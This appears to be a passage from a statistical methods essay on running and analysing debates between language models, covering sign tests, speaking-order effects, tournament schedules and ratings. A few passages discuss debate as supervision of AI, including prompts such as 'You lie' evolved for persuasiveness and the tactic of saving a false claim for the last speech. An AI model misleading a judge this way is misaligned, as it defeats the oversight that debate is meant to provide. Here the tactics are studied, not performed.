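
Medical statisticians have long faced this problem. *Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (Kartsonaki and Cox, 2020) describes a design in which one member of each pair receives one of two treatments, the other member receives the other, and each either succeeds or fails. A pair is concordant if both members have the same outcome and discordant otherwise. In 1947 McNemar proposed discarding the concordant pairs and testing whether the two treatments succeed equally often in the discordant ones.

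To apply this to debates, we treat each topic as a pair and its two debates as the members. The treatment is the model that defends side 1, and success means that side 1 wins. A split topic is concordant, since side 1 had the same result whichever model defended it. A topic is discordant if the same model won both debates, which makes the terms easy to mix up. For example, if 13b won both, side 1 won with 13b and lost with 7b.

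McNemar's test on these data is therefore the sign test above. StatsDirect's *McNemar Chi-square and Exact test for Matched Pairs* likewise describes the exact version as a special case of the sign test. Other versions give different answers in small samples:

| Version | p for 6 to 0 | p for 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| Mid-p | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| Chi-square, uncorrected | 0.014 | 0.025 |

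The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI, notes that statisticians often prefer it for small and moderate samples. With so few informative topics, an experimenter should choose the version before seeing the results, because here 5 to 0 is significant under one version and not the other.

In 1969 Gart published an exact test for crossover trials that allows for an effect of the treatment period. Debate experiments need this test when the same model opens both debates on a topic. Suppose A opens both debates on half of the topics and B opens both on the other half. The odds that the opener wins both debates, against losing both, are e^(2(γ + θ)) in the first group and e^(2(γ − θ)) in the second. An advantage for opening raises both odds by the same factor, so only a difference in skill can make the odds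 differ. Gart's test compares the two groups using Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two-by-two tables.

Moniri's debates don't need this correction because the opener always defends side 1. The order effect is therefore part of s and drops out of the plain sign test.

### The average score and its standard error

The average score over all 50 debates is the natural measure of how often 13b would win, which the sign test doesn't estimate. 13b won 30 debates and tied one. Counting the tie as half a point, it scored 30.5 out of 50, or 61%, which is 22 percentage points more than 7b.

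The standard error of this figure measures how much it would typically vary if the experiment were repeated. The obvious method treats the 50 debates as independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.61 × 0.39 / 50), or about 6.9 points, and a 95% interval from about 47% to 75%. On that calculation, the models could well be equal.

But the debates aren't independent, because each topic appears twice. The better method is to use one score per topic. 13b scored 50% on 19 topics, 100% on five and 75% on one. These 25 scores have a standard deviation of 20.5 points, and dividing by √25 gives a standard error of 4.1 points. The 95% interval becomes roughly 52.5% to 69.5%.

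When one side of a topic is easier to defend, swapping sides gives 13b the easier side in one debate and the harder side in the other, so its two results tend to differ. The correlation between them is about −0.64. This negative correlation reduces the variance of their average, so treating the results as independent makes the estimate look less precise than it is. Repeated measurements on the same item usually resemble each other, and treating those as independent makes an estimate look more precise than it is. That would have happened here if 13b had defended side 1 in both debates, since it would mostly have won both or lost both.

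Crossover trials gain precision in a similar way. *Chapter 12 Crossover trials*, from an online statistics textbook, gives equations in which a term for each patient's own condition cancels when one of that patient's results is subtracted from the other. The gain is large for 13b and 7b, since reaching a standard error of 4.1 points at the same win rate would take about 140 independent debates, each on its own topic.

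The interval based on this smaller standard error relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when only six topics differ from 50%, so the exact sign test is a safer guide to whether the models differ. Lopsided topics also shrink both the standard error and the lead. If every topic had an unbeatable side, each model would score 50% on every topic, and both the lead and the standard error would be zero, however much better one model argued.

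### What to do with the split topics

In the logistic model, the 19 topics dropped out of 25 are not evidence that the two language models are equally skilled, because a large enough s produces a split whatever their skill. Kartsonaki and Cox report that statisticians have often felt uneasy about dropping such pairs, especially when there are many, because the pairs seem to be evidence that the treatments are equivalent.

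The sign test does not show how large the difference is in practice. Suppose that 13b had won 6 topics to 0 with 594 splits instead of 19. The p-value would still be 0.031, but 13b's lead in win rate would be only 1 percentage point. Kartsonaki and Cox give a second analysis that estimates the difference between two probabilities, which here are the chances that side 1 wins when 13b defends it and when 7b defends it. The estimate is the number of outright wins for 13b minus the number for 7b, divided by the total number of topics, including splits. The topic-based average above is the same calculation in another form. An experimenter should report both results, the outright wins to show which model is better and the average over all topics to show how much the difference matters on that list.

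Kartsonaki and Cox also explain that discarding the concordant pairs seems inevitable if the differences between pairs can take any value, but that some information about θ may be recoverable if there are grounds for limiting those differences. The debates between copies are evidence against such a limit for Moniri's topics, because they suggest that s is large on most of those topics.

#### Using the judge's scores

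Adding up the margins in GPT-4's scores might reveal a hint in a split if one model won by a wide margin and lost by a narrow one, but the judge used very little of its ten-point scale. In the 50 debates between 13b and 7b, the margin was one point in 42, two points in seven and zero in one.

On 14 of the 19 split topics, the two margins cancel exactly. On the other five, their sum favours 7b three times and 13b twice, so the split topics don't help separate the models.

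Using margins can weaken the result. Adding both margins on every topic puts 13b ahead by 10 points. If the models were equal, each topic's total would be equally likely to favour either one, so we can compare those 10 points with the sums we get by reversing the signs of the topic totals in every possible combination. This gives a p-value of 0.075, compared with 0.031 for the 6 to 0 score. The one-point differences on the split topics seem to have added more noise than information.

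Measuring how strongly the judge favours each debater may work better than counting wins. Reedi and colleagues recorded the log-probability that the judge model assigned to choosing each debater, then added these up over the four configurations of a match. The debater with the higher total won. If the judge must choose one of the two, the difference between the totals is the sum of the judge's log-odds. Suppose a judge gives A a 95% chance in the debate where A has the easier side and 20% in the other. Each debater wins once, but the log-odds for A are 2.94 and −1.39, so their sum favours A.

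This is close to the average of log-odds that isolates θ in the equation, with two differences. The judge's probability reflects its confidence about one transcript, not how much the speeches would vary in a rerun. The sum is also sensitive to extreme values, so a report of 99.9% in one debate can outweigh the judge's moderate preferences in the other three. Reedi and colleagues then used the sum only to decide who won each match, and awarded a single point per match regardless of the margin.

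#### Patients with no preference

In trials that ask patients which of two treatments they prefer, a patient with no preference is the equivalent of a split topic. *Preference, satisfaction and critical errors with Genuair and Breezhaler inhalers*, a crossover trial in lung disease, used the Mainland–Gart test (another name for Gart's test) for its main comparison and Prescott's test, which also includes patients without a preference, for a sensitivity analysis. *The VEPRO trial*, which compared two kinds of spectacle lens, used Prescott's test for its primary analysis.

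The protocol in *Comparative evaluation of standardized imaging-guided contact selection for subthalamic deep brain stimulation* compared four tests in simulations. It found that Prescott's test was the most likely to detect a real difference in samples below 60, ahead of McNemar's test, the sign test and a permutation test.

An experimenter could use Prescott's test on debates by randomly dividing the topics into two groups, as in the example where A opens on one half and B on the other. A split would count as halfway between winning both debates and losing both. Moniri's debates have no such groups, so the test can't extract any information from their 19 splits.

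#### Choosing better topics

Avoiding splits in the first place is probably more productive. On eight of the 25 topics, the same side won every debate between copies for all eight models. Each of those topics also ended in a split between 13b and 7b, so 16 of the 50 debates between those two models did not help separate them. A pilot in which one model debates itself a few times would identify most such topics, and the experimenter could replace them. The result would then apply only to topics with two defensible sides, but those are usually what people ranking debaters care about.

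### Ties and recounting

Ties are few, but they need careful handling. The judge, GPT-4, was instructed to name side 1 or side 2 as the winner, with no option for a tie. Yet the tables record some debates with equal scores as ties and others as wins for one side.

Moniri and colleagues also count a win plus a tie on the same topic inconsistently. This combination occurred on three topics when Llama-3-70b debated Vicuna-13b. In the table, two of them are wins for Llama-3-70b and the third is a tie. In the topic table for Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7b, Llama wins 11 topics, two of them with a win and a tie, but the score in the summary table is 9 to 0.

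Counting a win and a tie as a topic won does not bias the sign test. If the models are equally good from each side, A is as likely to get that combination as B. The coin-toss argument therefore still holds, although the formula e^(2θ) is no longer exact because the equation doesn't allow for ties. The 6 to 0 result is valid if the rule was fixed in advance. An experimenter who hasn't fixed a rule should report both counts. The choice also affects Mixtral's 8 to 1 victory over Llama-2-7b, which becomes 7 to 1 when the topic with a tie is left out, raising p from 0.039 to 0.070.

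Some entries are wrong. The only topic GPT-3.5 wins against GPT-4 depends on a debate that the table gives to GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 scored 9 and GPT-3.5 scored 7. The table for Mixtral against GPT-4 repeats the results for Vicuna-13b against GPT-4, so readers can't check that pairing. None of this overturns the general ranking, but a reanalysis should start from the individual debates rather than the column of overall winners.

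### A second judge and three human readers

The comparison between 13b and 7b has one partial replication. With Llama-3-70b as judge, the printed score was 7 to 0, but one of the seven topics was actually a split. The corrected score is 6 to 0, excluding ties, and 13b's average is 62%, almost the same as under GPT-4. 13b won three topics under both judges (the Olympics, Halloween and school uniforms). This makes it more likely that 13b is the better debater. Combining the two scores in a single sign test would be a mistake, though, unless the second judge read newly written speeches.

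Moniri and colleagues also asked three student volunteers to read the 50 debates between Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b. The volunteers agreed with GPT-4's verdict on 43, 41 and 38 debates, or 81.3% overall, and the researchers take this as support for using GPT-4 as judge.

The effect of side makes that figure hard to interpret. GPT-4 split 18 of the 25 topics in this pairing, giving each model one debate, and gave both debates to Llama-2-70b on the other seven. A reader could ignore the quality of the speeches and pick the same side in both debates on each topic. If that reader shared GPT-4's view of the easier side on the split topics, they would match both verdicts on those 18 topics and one verdict on each of the other seven, for a total of 43 out of 50, as many as the best volunteer. The volunteers may have judged the debating much as GPT-4 did, but shared opinions about bottled water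 and golf could produce the same agreement. It would be more informative to compare which model the volunteers and GPT-4 each favoured across both debates on a topic.

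## Experiments that vary who speaks first

Side 1 opened every debate that Moniri and colleagues ran, so their data show only the combined effect of side and speaking order. Later experiments varied who speaks first, and their results differ on which position has the advantage. In one, a judge model usually favoured the second debater. In another, the model that spoke first had much more influence on the group's answer.

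### Second speakers before a model judge

In 2025, Carro and colleagues ran sequential and simultaneous debates on the same questions. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a teacher should ignore a student's cheating. They then asked four models for their views: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145.

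The same four models then debated each other, each giving three speeches of about 200 words. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model. Each of the six pairs debated every question twice in each format, which makes 290 sequential debates per pair.

If speaking order made no difference, the number of these debates won by the second debater would follow a binomial distribution with n = 290 and p = 0.5. Its mean is 145 and its standard deviation is 8.5, so 163 wins (56%) would be significant at the 5% level. In five of the six pairings, the second debater's total was far above the expected range. The exception was o3 against Gemini, where o3 won 76% of the debates. This gap in skill makes an order effect only slightly harder to see. An advantage that gives second debaters 62% of the wins between equal models would still give them about 59% here, or 171 wins. The order effect was therefore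 probably weaker in this pairing.

The binomial test treats the 290 debates as independent, although they cover only 145 questions. Even if both debates on a question always gave the second debater the same result, the threshold for significance would rise only to 170 wins, so totals far from an even split would still be significant. The five significant pairings share their questions and their judge, so they are not five separate confirmations.

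### When debaters choose their own sides

How the models got their sides is a bigger problem. In the simultaneous debates, each model defended both sides of every question. In the sequential debates, the opener chose its side and the other model had to take the opposite one. The other model then opened a second debate and made its own choice. The result depends on whether the two models prefer the same side:

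| Preferences | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer side 1 | A opens on side 1, B defends side 2 | B opens on side 1, A defends side 2 |
| A prefers side 1, B prefers side 2 | A opens on side 1, B defends side 2 | B opens on side 2, A defends side 1 |

When both models prefer side 1, they exchange sides between debates, which makes the comparison between them fair. But whoever speaks second defends side 2 both times, so the advantage of speaking second can't be separated from the advantage of having side 2. When the models prefer different sides, each side speaks first once, which gives a fair test of speaking order. But one model defends side 1 in both debates and may win both only because that side is easier.

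The paper's appendix justifies the binomial test by stating that each debater argues both stances, but according to the methods section, models that chose opposite stances kept them in the rerun. The methods section is probably right, since its account follows from how the models chose their stances. Even if the appendix were right, the test would still be confounded on questions where both models chose the same stance.

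This confounding probably favours the second debater. When Carro and colleagues asked a model to choose its side, they described a judge whose character was designed to conflict with the model's own belief. A model that had ranked duty above revenge, for example, would read that the judge was vindictive. The models often switched to the side such a judge would like, so many openers defended a position they had earlier rejected and left the second debater with the one they had accepted. But Haiku, the actual judge, was never given this character and was told to stay objective. If Haiku also accepted the position left to the second debater, the second debater had the easier side. The reported advantage of speaking second could come partly or even wholly from this difference in sides.

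Haiku's consistency supports this concern and shows that the answer a debater had to defend mattered a great deal. In the sequential format, Haiku gave 12 verdicts on each question and chose its more frequent answer 85.9% of the time on average, close to the 84.5% for simultaneous debates. A judge that tossed a coin would average about 61% over 12 verdicts and 58% over 24, because the more frequent answer always gets at least half the verdicts.

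This consistency also limits how large a pure order effect could be. Suppose each answer's defender speaks second in six of the 12 debates, and Haiku gives one answer 10 of the 12 verdicts. That answer can win at most six debates from the second slot and the other can win at most two, so second debaters win at most eight of the 12. At an average consistency of 85.9%, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 64%, or 186 wins out of 290. If second debaters won more than that on average across the six pairings, Haiku's preferred answer must have come from the second debater more often than from the first.

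A better estimate of the order effect would use only questions where the two models chose opposite sides. Carro and colleagues published their data and code, so this may not require new debates.

### The debater's belief or the judge's

All four models did better when they defended their own earlier answers. In *Are AI debaters more persuasive when they believe what they're arguing?*, a short public summary of the research, Spinelli and Carro attribute this to debaters arguing for positions that match their prior beliefs. That would be an interaction between model and side, but there is a simpler explanation.

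Almost everyone would give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, or whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. If all four debaters and Haiku, which judges the debates, reject the bribe, whoever argues against it is defending a position that both it and Haiku already hold. Swapping sides can't separate the effect of the debater's belief from the effect of Haiku's agreement, because both favor the same side.

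Let α be the advantage, in log-odds, of a debater that believes its side over one that doesn't. Debates between A and B on a single topic can't measure α, whether or not the two models believe the same side. If both believe side 1, A's log-odds of winning are θ + δ + α on side 1 and θ − δ − α on side 2, so the debates determine the sum δ + α but not α itself. If A believes side 1 and B believes side 2, both defend their own beliefs in one debate and neither does in the other, so the advantage cancels in both.

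Adding a third model, C, lets us isolate the effect of a debater's belief. Suppose A believes side 1, B believes side 2, and each debates C from both sides. We can measure how much A gains by moving from side 2 to side 1, and how much B gains from the same move. The judge's opinion and C's beliefs affect both gains equally, so subtracting one gain from the other leaves only the effect of A's and B's beliefs. This works only on questions where A and B disagree. The paper's ratings pool all the questions, so they don't provide this comparison.

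Another result fits the simpler explanation. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments, one for and one against the belief of the model that wrote both. GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments against the model's belief on relevance, clarity and evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). If belief helped models to argue well, we would expect the opposite. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing for something one disbelieves takes more effort and produces more elaborate text. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the lower-rated arguments won more debates. A debate judge that already agreed with those arguments would explain it. The evidence isn't decisive, because GPT-5-chat wasn't the judge in the debates and it read each argument on its own.

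The easiest improvement would be to ask Haiku each question before it reads any debate. The experimenter could then check whether a debater still benefits from arguing for what it believes when Haiku holds the opposite view. Carro and colleagues list measuring the judge's beliefs as future work.

### Four debates for every match

Reedi and colleagues avoid the problem of chosen sides by running the full matched set. They were developing prompts that tell a debater how to argue, such as "You use data to help your argument" and "You lie". Two copies of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, argue for different answers to a question about a short story, and a judge from the same model family decides between them without having read the story. Each match between two prompts consists of four debates, so that each prompt defends both the correct and the incorrect answer from both speaking slots.

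In each of 20 generations, the better half of the prompts survived and a model wrote new variants of them. One version of the experiment selected prompts that won debates, while the other selected pairs of prompts that helped the judge find the correct answer. Reedi and colleagues compared how far the judge's accuracy fell from the training questions to new ones.

Selecting for persuasion gave the better result in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The largest advantage, 13.9 percentage points, came from the smallest model with three training questions. With 100 questions, selecting for persuasion was better by 0.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.2 points for the 72-billion one, but worse by 1.6 points for the 32-billion one. The confidence intervals come from resampling the 15 best entries in each condition, not the questions, so they leave out the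 uncertainty from testing on only three questions. The large effects therefore need replication on more questions.

The four-run design is useful beyond this result because it separates the judge's accuracy from any benefit or harm of speaking first. Two side-swapped debates in which the correct answer always opens would compare A with B fairly, but the judge's accuracy would include the effect of speaking first.

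In an invented example, the judge is right in 60% of debates when the correct side speaks first and 75% when it speaks second. The average accuracy is 67.5%, and the second debater wins 57.5% of the time. An experimenter who ran only two of the four debates would report an accuracy of 60% or 75%, depending on which two. A developer using debate as supervision would want to know whether the correct side has to speak last to win. Reedi and colleagues used the four debates only to decide each match and did not report the effect of order separately, though their match records should contain the data needed to calculate it.

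### A strong model before or after two weak ones

Xu and colleagues studied teams that deliberate instead of competing for a judge's verdict, so the agents can change their positions. Each team had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. All three answered a multiple-choice question in turn and updated their answers over four rounds before a majority vote.

The experiment tested ten combinations of models on four benchmarks, with the strong model speaking either first or last. This gave 40 matched cells, each with the same models and questions in both orders. Each benchmark contributed 200 questions except GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

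The main outcome was influence. Xu and colleagues first recorded each model's answer on its own. They then took the questions on which the strong and weak models disagreed and the team's final answer was one of their two. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the team chose the strong model's answer.

| Outcome | Strong model last | Strong model first | Mean paired difference | Standard deviation of differences |
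|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model's influence | 58.8% | 79.8% | 21.0 points | 13.2 points |
| Team's accuracy | 66.4% | 68.8% | 2.3 points | 2.9 points |

For both influence and accuracy, a paired t-test, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a sign test and a mixed-effects model all gave p-values below 0.001. When the strong model spoke first, influence was higher in all 40 cells, by 0.1 to 58.5 points. Accuracy was higher in 30 cells, lower in eight and unchanged in two. About half of the average gain in accuracy came from one benchmark, SuperGPQA, where accuracy rose from 49.3% to 54.0%.

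Chance is very unlikely to explain the result, but the 40 cells overlap heavily because the strong model was always Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, combined with the same five weak models. A strong model from another company might hold its position better when it speaks last. Speaking last also reduced influence less when the accuracy gap between the strong and weak models was larger, by about 0.4 points for each extra point of gap.

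One example shows how the strong model loses influence. The models were asked what determines the standard dimensions of a machine key, a small part that fixes a wheel or gear to a shaft. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the diameter of the shaft does. In the team, two copies of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite spoke first and chose the thickness of the key. The stronger model immediately agreed with them, so it never gave the team its correct answer. When it was prompted to challenge flaws and resist changing its answer, it stuck with the shaft diameter, and both weaker copies switched to that answer in the next round.

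Across all 40 cells, the same instruction raised the strong model's influence by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6 points. The order effect therefore seems to arise partly because the strong model gives way too easily. It may also arise because a strong model that speaks last faces two agents that usually agree, whereas when the strong model speaks first, the first weak agent reads only one earlier answer. Putting the strong model between the two weak ones would help to separate the effect of speaking late from the effect of facing a majority.

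### Political discussions in six orders

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, also studied discussion among three agents, but without a vote. The agents played a Republican, a Democrat and a politically neutral American. They gave opening statements, argued for ten rounds and then made closing statements. The two partisans tried to influence the neutral agent, but the debate had no winner. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated each statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a position on the topic.

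Bandaru and colleagues tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. Each agent spoke in each position twice and ahead of each other agent three times, so no agent had a better position overall. Order affected the average attitude in discussions of abortion (p = 0.00017), climate change (p = 0.000035) and gun violence (p = 0.010). All three agents tended to sound more right-leaning early on if the Republican opened and more left-leaning if the Democrat did. By the closing statements, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

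For their main experiments, they fixed the order as neutral, Republican, Democrat, so that no partisan would set the tone. But the Democrat still always spoke after the Republican. One of their main findings is that Republican agents drifted towards the other two during the discussion. They attribute this to a bias in the models, which is plausible, but party and speaking position are confounded in these experiments. Rotating the six orders across the ten runs of each experiment would have largely balanced speaking position between the parties without adding runs.

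### Why the direction differs

The three experiments that compared speaking orders differ in what decides the outcome:

| Experiment | What decides the outcome | Position with more influence |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | A judge model | Second, though the choice of sides may explain part of it |
| Xu and colleagues | A vote among the agents | First |
| Bandaru and colleagues | Nothing (each statement gets an attitude score) | First, but only early in the discussion |

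Seeing the other speaker's text has opposite effects in a contest and in a deliberation. Carro's debaters were told never to concede, so the second debater could use the opening speech only to find weaknesses to attack. Xu's agents read earlier answers as advice and then had to give an updated answer, so those earlier answers could persuade them. The tendency to stay close to the first answer is called anchoring, and it gives the first speaker an advantage only if later speakers are free to change their positions.

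Speaking last also matters more when a judge, rather than the debaters, decides the outcome. In a sequential debate, the second debater's final speech goes unanswered, and the judge reads it just before giving a verdict. In Xu's teams, the last speaker can't persuade anyone in the final round, because the other two have already given their final answers.

An experimenter could separate the effect of speaking last from the effect of being able to reply by changing the order within a debate. In a two-round debate, the usual order is A, B, A, B. With the order A, B, B, A, model A speaks both first and last. If B's advantage disappears or reverses, speaking last was probably an important cause, though B also loses its chance to answer A's second speech. In a third version, both models would write their final speeches without seeing each other's, so B would keep its first reply but lose its last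 one.

The order in which the judge reads the texts could also contribute to the result in Carro's experiment, since the second debater's text always comes later in the transcript. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that kept the agents' texts fixed and changed only their positions in the prompt. Later texts had more influence in that work, whereas earlier speakers had more influence in Xu's experiment. A preference for later text can therefore coexist with an advantage for earlier speakers.

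### What simultaneous debate changes

If the models wrote simultaneously, the second debater would lose its extra reply, and no model could anchor on another's answer in the first round of a deliberation. The strong Gemini model would then have had to state its correct answer about the machine key before reading the two wrong ones, though it would still have been outnumbered.

In the simultaneous format, both debaters write their final speeches without seeing the other's, so each can still save a false claim for the end, when its opponent can't refute it. In the sequential format, only the second debater can do this. The simultaneous format is fairer to the debaters, but it may not be better for a judge who needs false claims exposed. One solution is to forbid new evidence in the last round, though someone would have to enforce the rule.

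Having both models give their opening speeches simultaneously also changes the skill that the experiment measures. These speeches can't respond to each other, which favors a model that builds a good case from scratch and gives one that is good at immediate rebuttal less chance to use that skill. Carro and colleagues may have observed this difference. o3 came first in both formats, but the ratings from sequential debates imply that GPT-4o would beat Gemini 49% of the time, compared with 58% in the simultaneous format. Carro and colleagues attribute the change to the format. But models chose their sides in one format and defended both in the other, so the allocation of sides might also have caused it. A fair comparison would assign sides the same way in both formats.

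Even when debaters write at the same time, the order in which the judge reads their speeches needs balancing. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a study of debates about code, logic and mathematics, a proposer defends a solution and a critic responds. They write their rebuttals simultaneously, but the judge always sees the critic's speech second, so a judge that favours the later text would favour the critic. Judging each transcript again with the rebuttals swapped would balance their order.

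The debate format used to rank models should match how the models will be used. If they will need to answer an opponent's latest point, sequential debates that alternate who speaks first are the better test, even though simultaneous debates are easier to balance.

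## Choosing opponents: round robins, Swiss tournaments and ratings

Swapping sides and speaking order makes a comparison between two models fair, but a ranking of many models also depends on which pairs meet. In this invented example, models A and B are equally good. Each beats the same weak model 75% of the time and the same strong model 25% of the time, and the models swap sides properly in all the debates.

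| Opponent | A's debates | A's wins | B's debates | B's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 80 | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| Strong model | 20 | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 100 | 35 |

If model A mostly debates a weak opponent and model B doesn't, A may win 65% of its debates and B only 35%, even if the two are equally good. An experimenter can prevent this by giving both models the same opponents, or correct for it afterwards with ratings that account for each opponent's strength.

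### Four ways to choose opponents

The schedule with the fewest pairings matches every model with one fixed opponent. Sixteen models need only 15 pairings, but the results show only how well each model does against that opponent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much the choice of opponent matters, using ordinary answers instead of debates. They took 20 models from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and used each one as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, two lists agreed on 61% of the ranks. These figures may overstate the disagreement, since two nearly equal models that trade places change two ranks.

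A fixed opponent also wastes debates on models much better or worse than itself. The information in a win or loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. This product is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.03 when one model wins 97% of the time.

In a round robin, every model meets every other, which takes 120 pairings for 16 models. All models face the same opponents, except that no model faces itself. A round robin needs more debates than a fixed-opponent schedule only if every pair must debate a full list of topics. Otherwise, the experimenter can run fewer debates per pair and keep the total the same. With equal totals and equally strong models, a round robin estimates the gap between two models with half the variance of a fixed-opponent schedule, excluding gaps to the fixed opponent itself.

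A Swiss tournament, like the one Reedi and colleagues used for their prompts, pairs players with similar records in each round. For 16 models, four rounds would take 32 pairings, eight per round. Most matches after the first round are fairly even and therefore informative, but strong models meet strong opponents, so their win rates fall towards 50%. The experimenter therefore can't rank models by win rate alone and needs ratings, or at least scores that account for the opponents' records.

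In an adaptive schedule, the experimenter chooses each opponent based on what is still uncertain about the ranking. To place a new model in an existing ranking, the experimenter can pair it with the model in the middle, then with one from the upper or lower half depending on the result, and keep narrowing the range in this way. Xu, Ruis and colleagues propose a version that recalculates the ratings along the way. It adds a model to a list of 20 with five pairings instead of 19, and its rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from a full round robin.

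| Schedule | Pairings for 16 models | Debates with 25 topics and swapped sides | What it balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | 15 | 750 | The opponent, but only one |
| Round robin | 120 | 6,000 | The whole field |
| Swiss, four rounds | 32 | 1,600 | Opponents' records within each match |
| Adaptive insertion | at most 49 | at most 2,450 | Nothing by design, so it relies on ratings |

The main danger of adaptive insertion is an early mistake. Suppose the new model has a 55% chance of winning each debate against the middle model. Over 100 independent debates, it has about a one in six chance of losing the match and moving into the wrong half of the list. Later pairings can correct this mistake only if the schedule allows the model to move back.

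The schedule may matter less than the judge. In the comparison by Xu, Ruis and colleagues, correcting for the judge's preference for long answers raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 95.0%. Moving from a fixed opponent to a round robin then raised it to 96.4%.

### A double round robin on benchmark questions

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* used a full round robin of eleven models, which makes 55 pairs. Each pair debated 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, twice, with the roles reversed the second time. This gave 5,500 debates, and each model took part in 1,000 of them.

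One model, called Pro, receives the benchmark's official answer and defends it. The other, called Con, is told that this answer has been rejected and must propose and defend an alternative. The judge, GPT-4o, sees the debate without knowing which answer is official. It can declare either side the winner or ask for another round, and Pro wins if the judge has not decided after five rounds.

This rule favours Pro, but each model is Pro equally often against every opponent, so it doesn't favour any model. But the swap is less exact than in a debate about banning cars, because Con invents its own alternative and the two debates on a question may be about different wrong answers. A model that picks a more plausible wrong answer has an easier side to argue, and this is counted as part of its skill when wins are tallied.

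DeepSeek V3 won the most debates (759), followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (718). Mistral 7B came last (230). The ranking broadly follows the models' accuracy when they answer the same questions alone. Exceptions include Mixtral 8×7B, which was tenth of eleven on accuracy, at 38%, but seventh in debates.

Differences in skill could outweigh the advantage of having the right answer. When Mistral 7B defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won only 10% of the debates. This result is useful for ranking the two models, but discouraging if the goal is for the judge to find the truth, because the judge usually chose the wrong answer that DeepSeek V3 had to invent.

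The two roles also help to detect memorisation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, which raised its accuracy on them from 50% to 82%. In 50 debates per role against DeepSeek V3, its win rate rose from 22% to 26% as Pro (two more wins) and fell from 12% to 6% as Con (three fewer). Against the original Llama, the fine-tuned model won 46% of 100 debates, which is compatible with no change. The results support the claim that memorising answers didn't make the model a much better debater, but there were too few debates to show that it became a worse one.

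### Balanced but not matched

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) used a much smaller schedule. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should share one carbon market. The first pairings were fixed in advance. Later ones followed a Swiss-style system that grouped models with similar records, and a final set of debates evened out the remaining differences. Eight models proposed a motion six times and opposed one six times, and the other two were one debate away from this.

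The design balances how often each model takes each role, but it doesn't match the debates. The researchers gave each pair different topics, to avoid advantages from a particular topic. When a model switched roles, its motion and opponent usually changed too. The design didn't guarantee that any debate had a partner in which the same two models exchanged sides on the same motion.

This would be a serious weakness for ranking the models. The opposing side won 71.7% of the debates according to a jury of AI models, and that advantage probably varied between motions. Suppose it was 90% on one motion and 50% on another. A model that opposed the first and proposed the second would be expected to win 70% of its debates even if it were no better than its opponents. With only about 12 debates per model, these differences would not reliably average out. A side-swapped round robin on all six motions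 would have taken 540 debates. The researchers generated 240 debates for about $13, so generating 540 would have cost roughly $30, not counting the judges.

Prasad and Nguyen were mainly studying the models' confidence, not ranking them. They asked each debater to state privately, after every speech, how likely it was to win. Average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the last ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both models' final estimates gave themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

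Unequal motions and opponents can't explain this. Exactly one debater wins each debate, so well-calibrated debaters must average 50% confidence, however lopsided the motion is. A model with an easy side could reasonably be more than 50% confident, but then its opponent should be below 50% by the same amount on average. The two debaters in each debate can therefore be compared with each other, and the result doesn't depend on the jury either.

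Matching matters when deciding which model is more overconfident. The debates between copies are better evidence for this comparison because every model argued both sides of all six motions. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek opened with an average confidence of 76.7%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash opened with 43.3%. The prompts stated that each model faced an equally capable copy of itself, but average confidence across all ten models still rose from 64.1% to 75.2% over the debate.

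### From verdicts to ratings

When models face different opponents, a rating system has to separate each model's strength from that of its opponents. The Bradley–Terry model does this with one assumption, that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1.

The formula follows directly. Choose any reference model R, and let πᵢ be the odds that model i beats R. The odds that i beats j are then the odds that i beats R times the odds that R beats j, or πᵢ / πⱼ. Converting odds to a probability gives

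P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

If βᵢ is the logarithm of πᵢ, the log-odds that i beats j are βᵢ − βⱼ, which is θ in the earlier equation. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) shows how several other starting points lead to the same formula, including the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom about how people choose.

The usual way to estimate the strengths is maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed results most probable. At those values, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In the opening example, if A and B are equally strong, A's expected number of wins is 80 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.25 = 65 and B's is 20 × 0.75 + 80 × 0.25 = 35. These match the observed totals, so the two models receive the same rating despite their different win rates.

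In a complete round robin with equally many debates per pair, ratings and total wins always give the same order, as they do for the eleven models above. Ratings are necessary when the schedule is incomplete, and they also measure the gaps between models.

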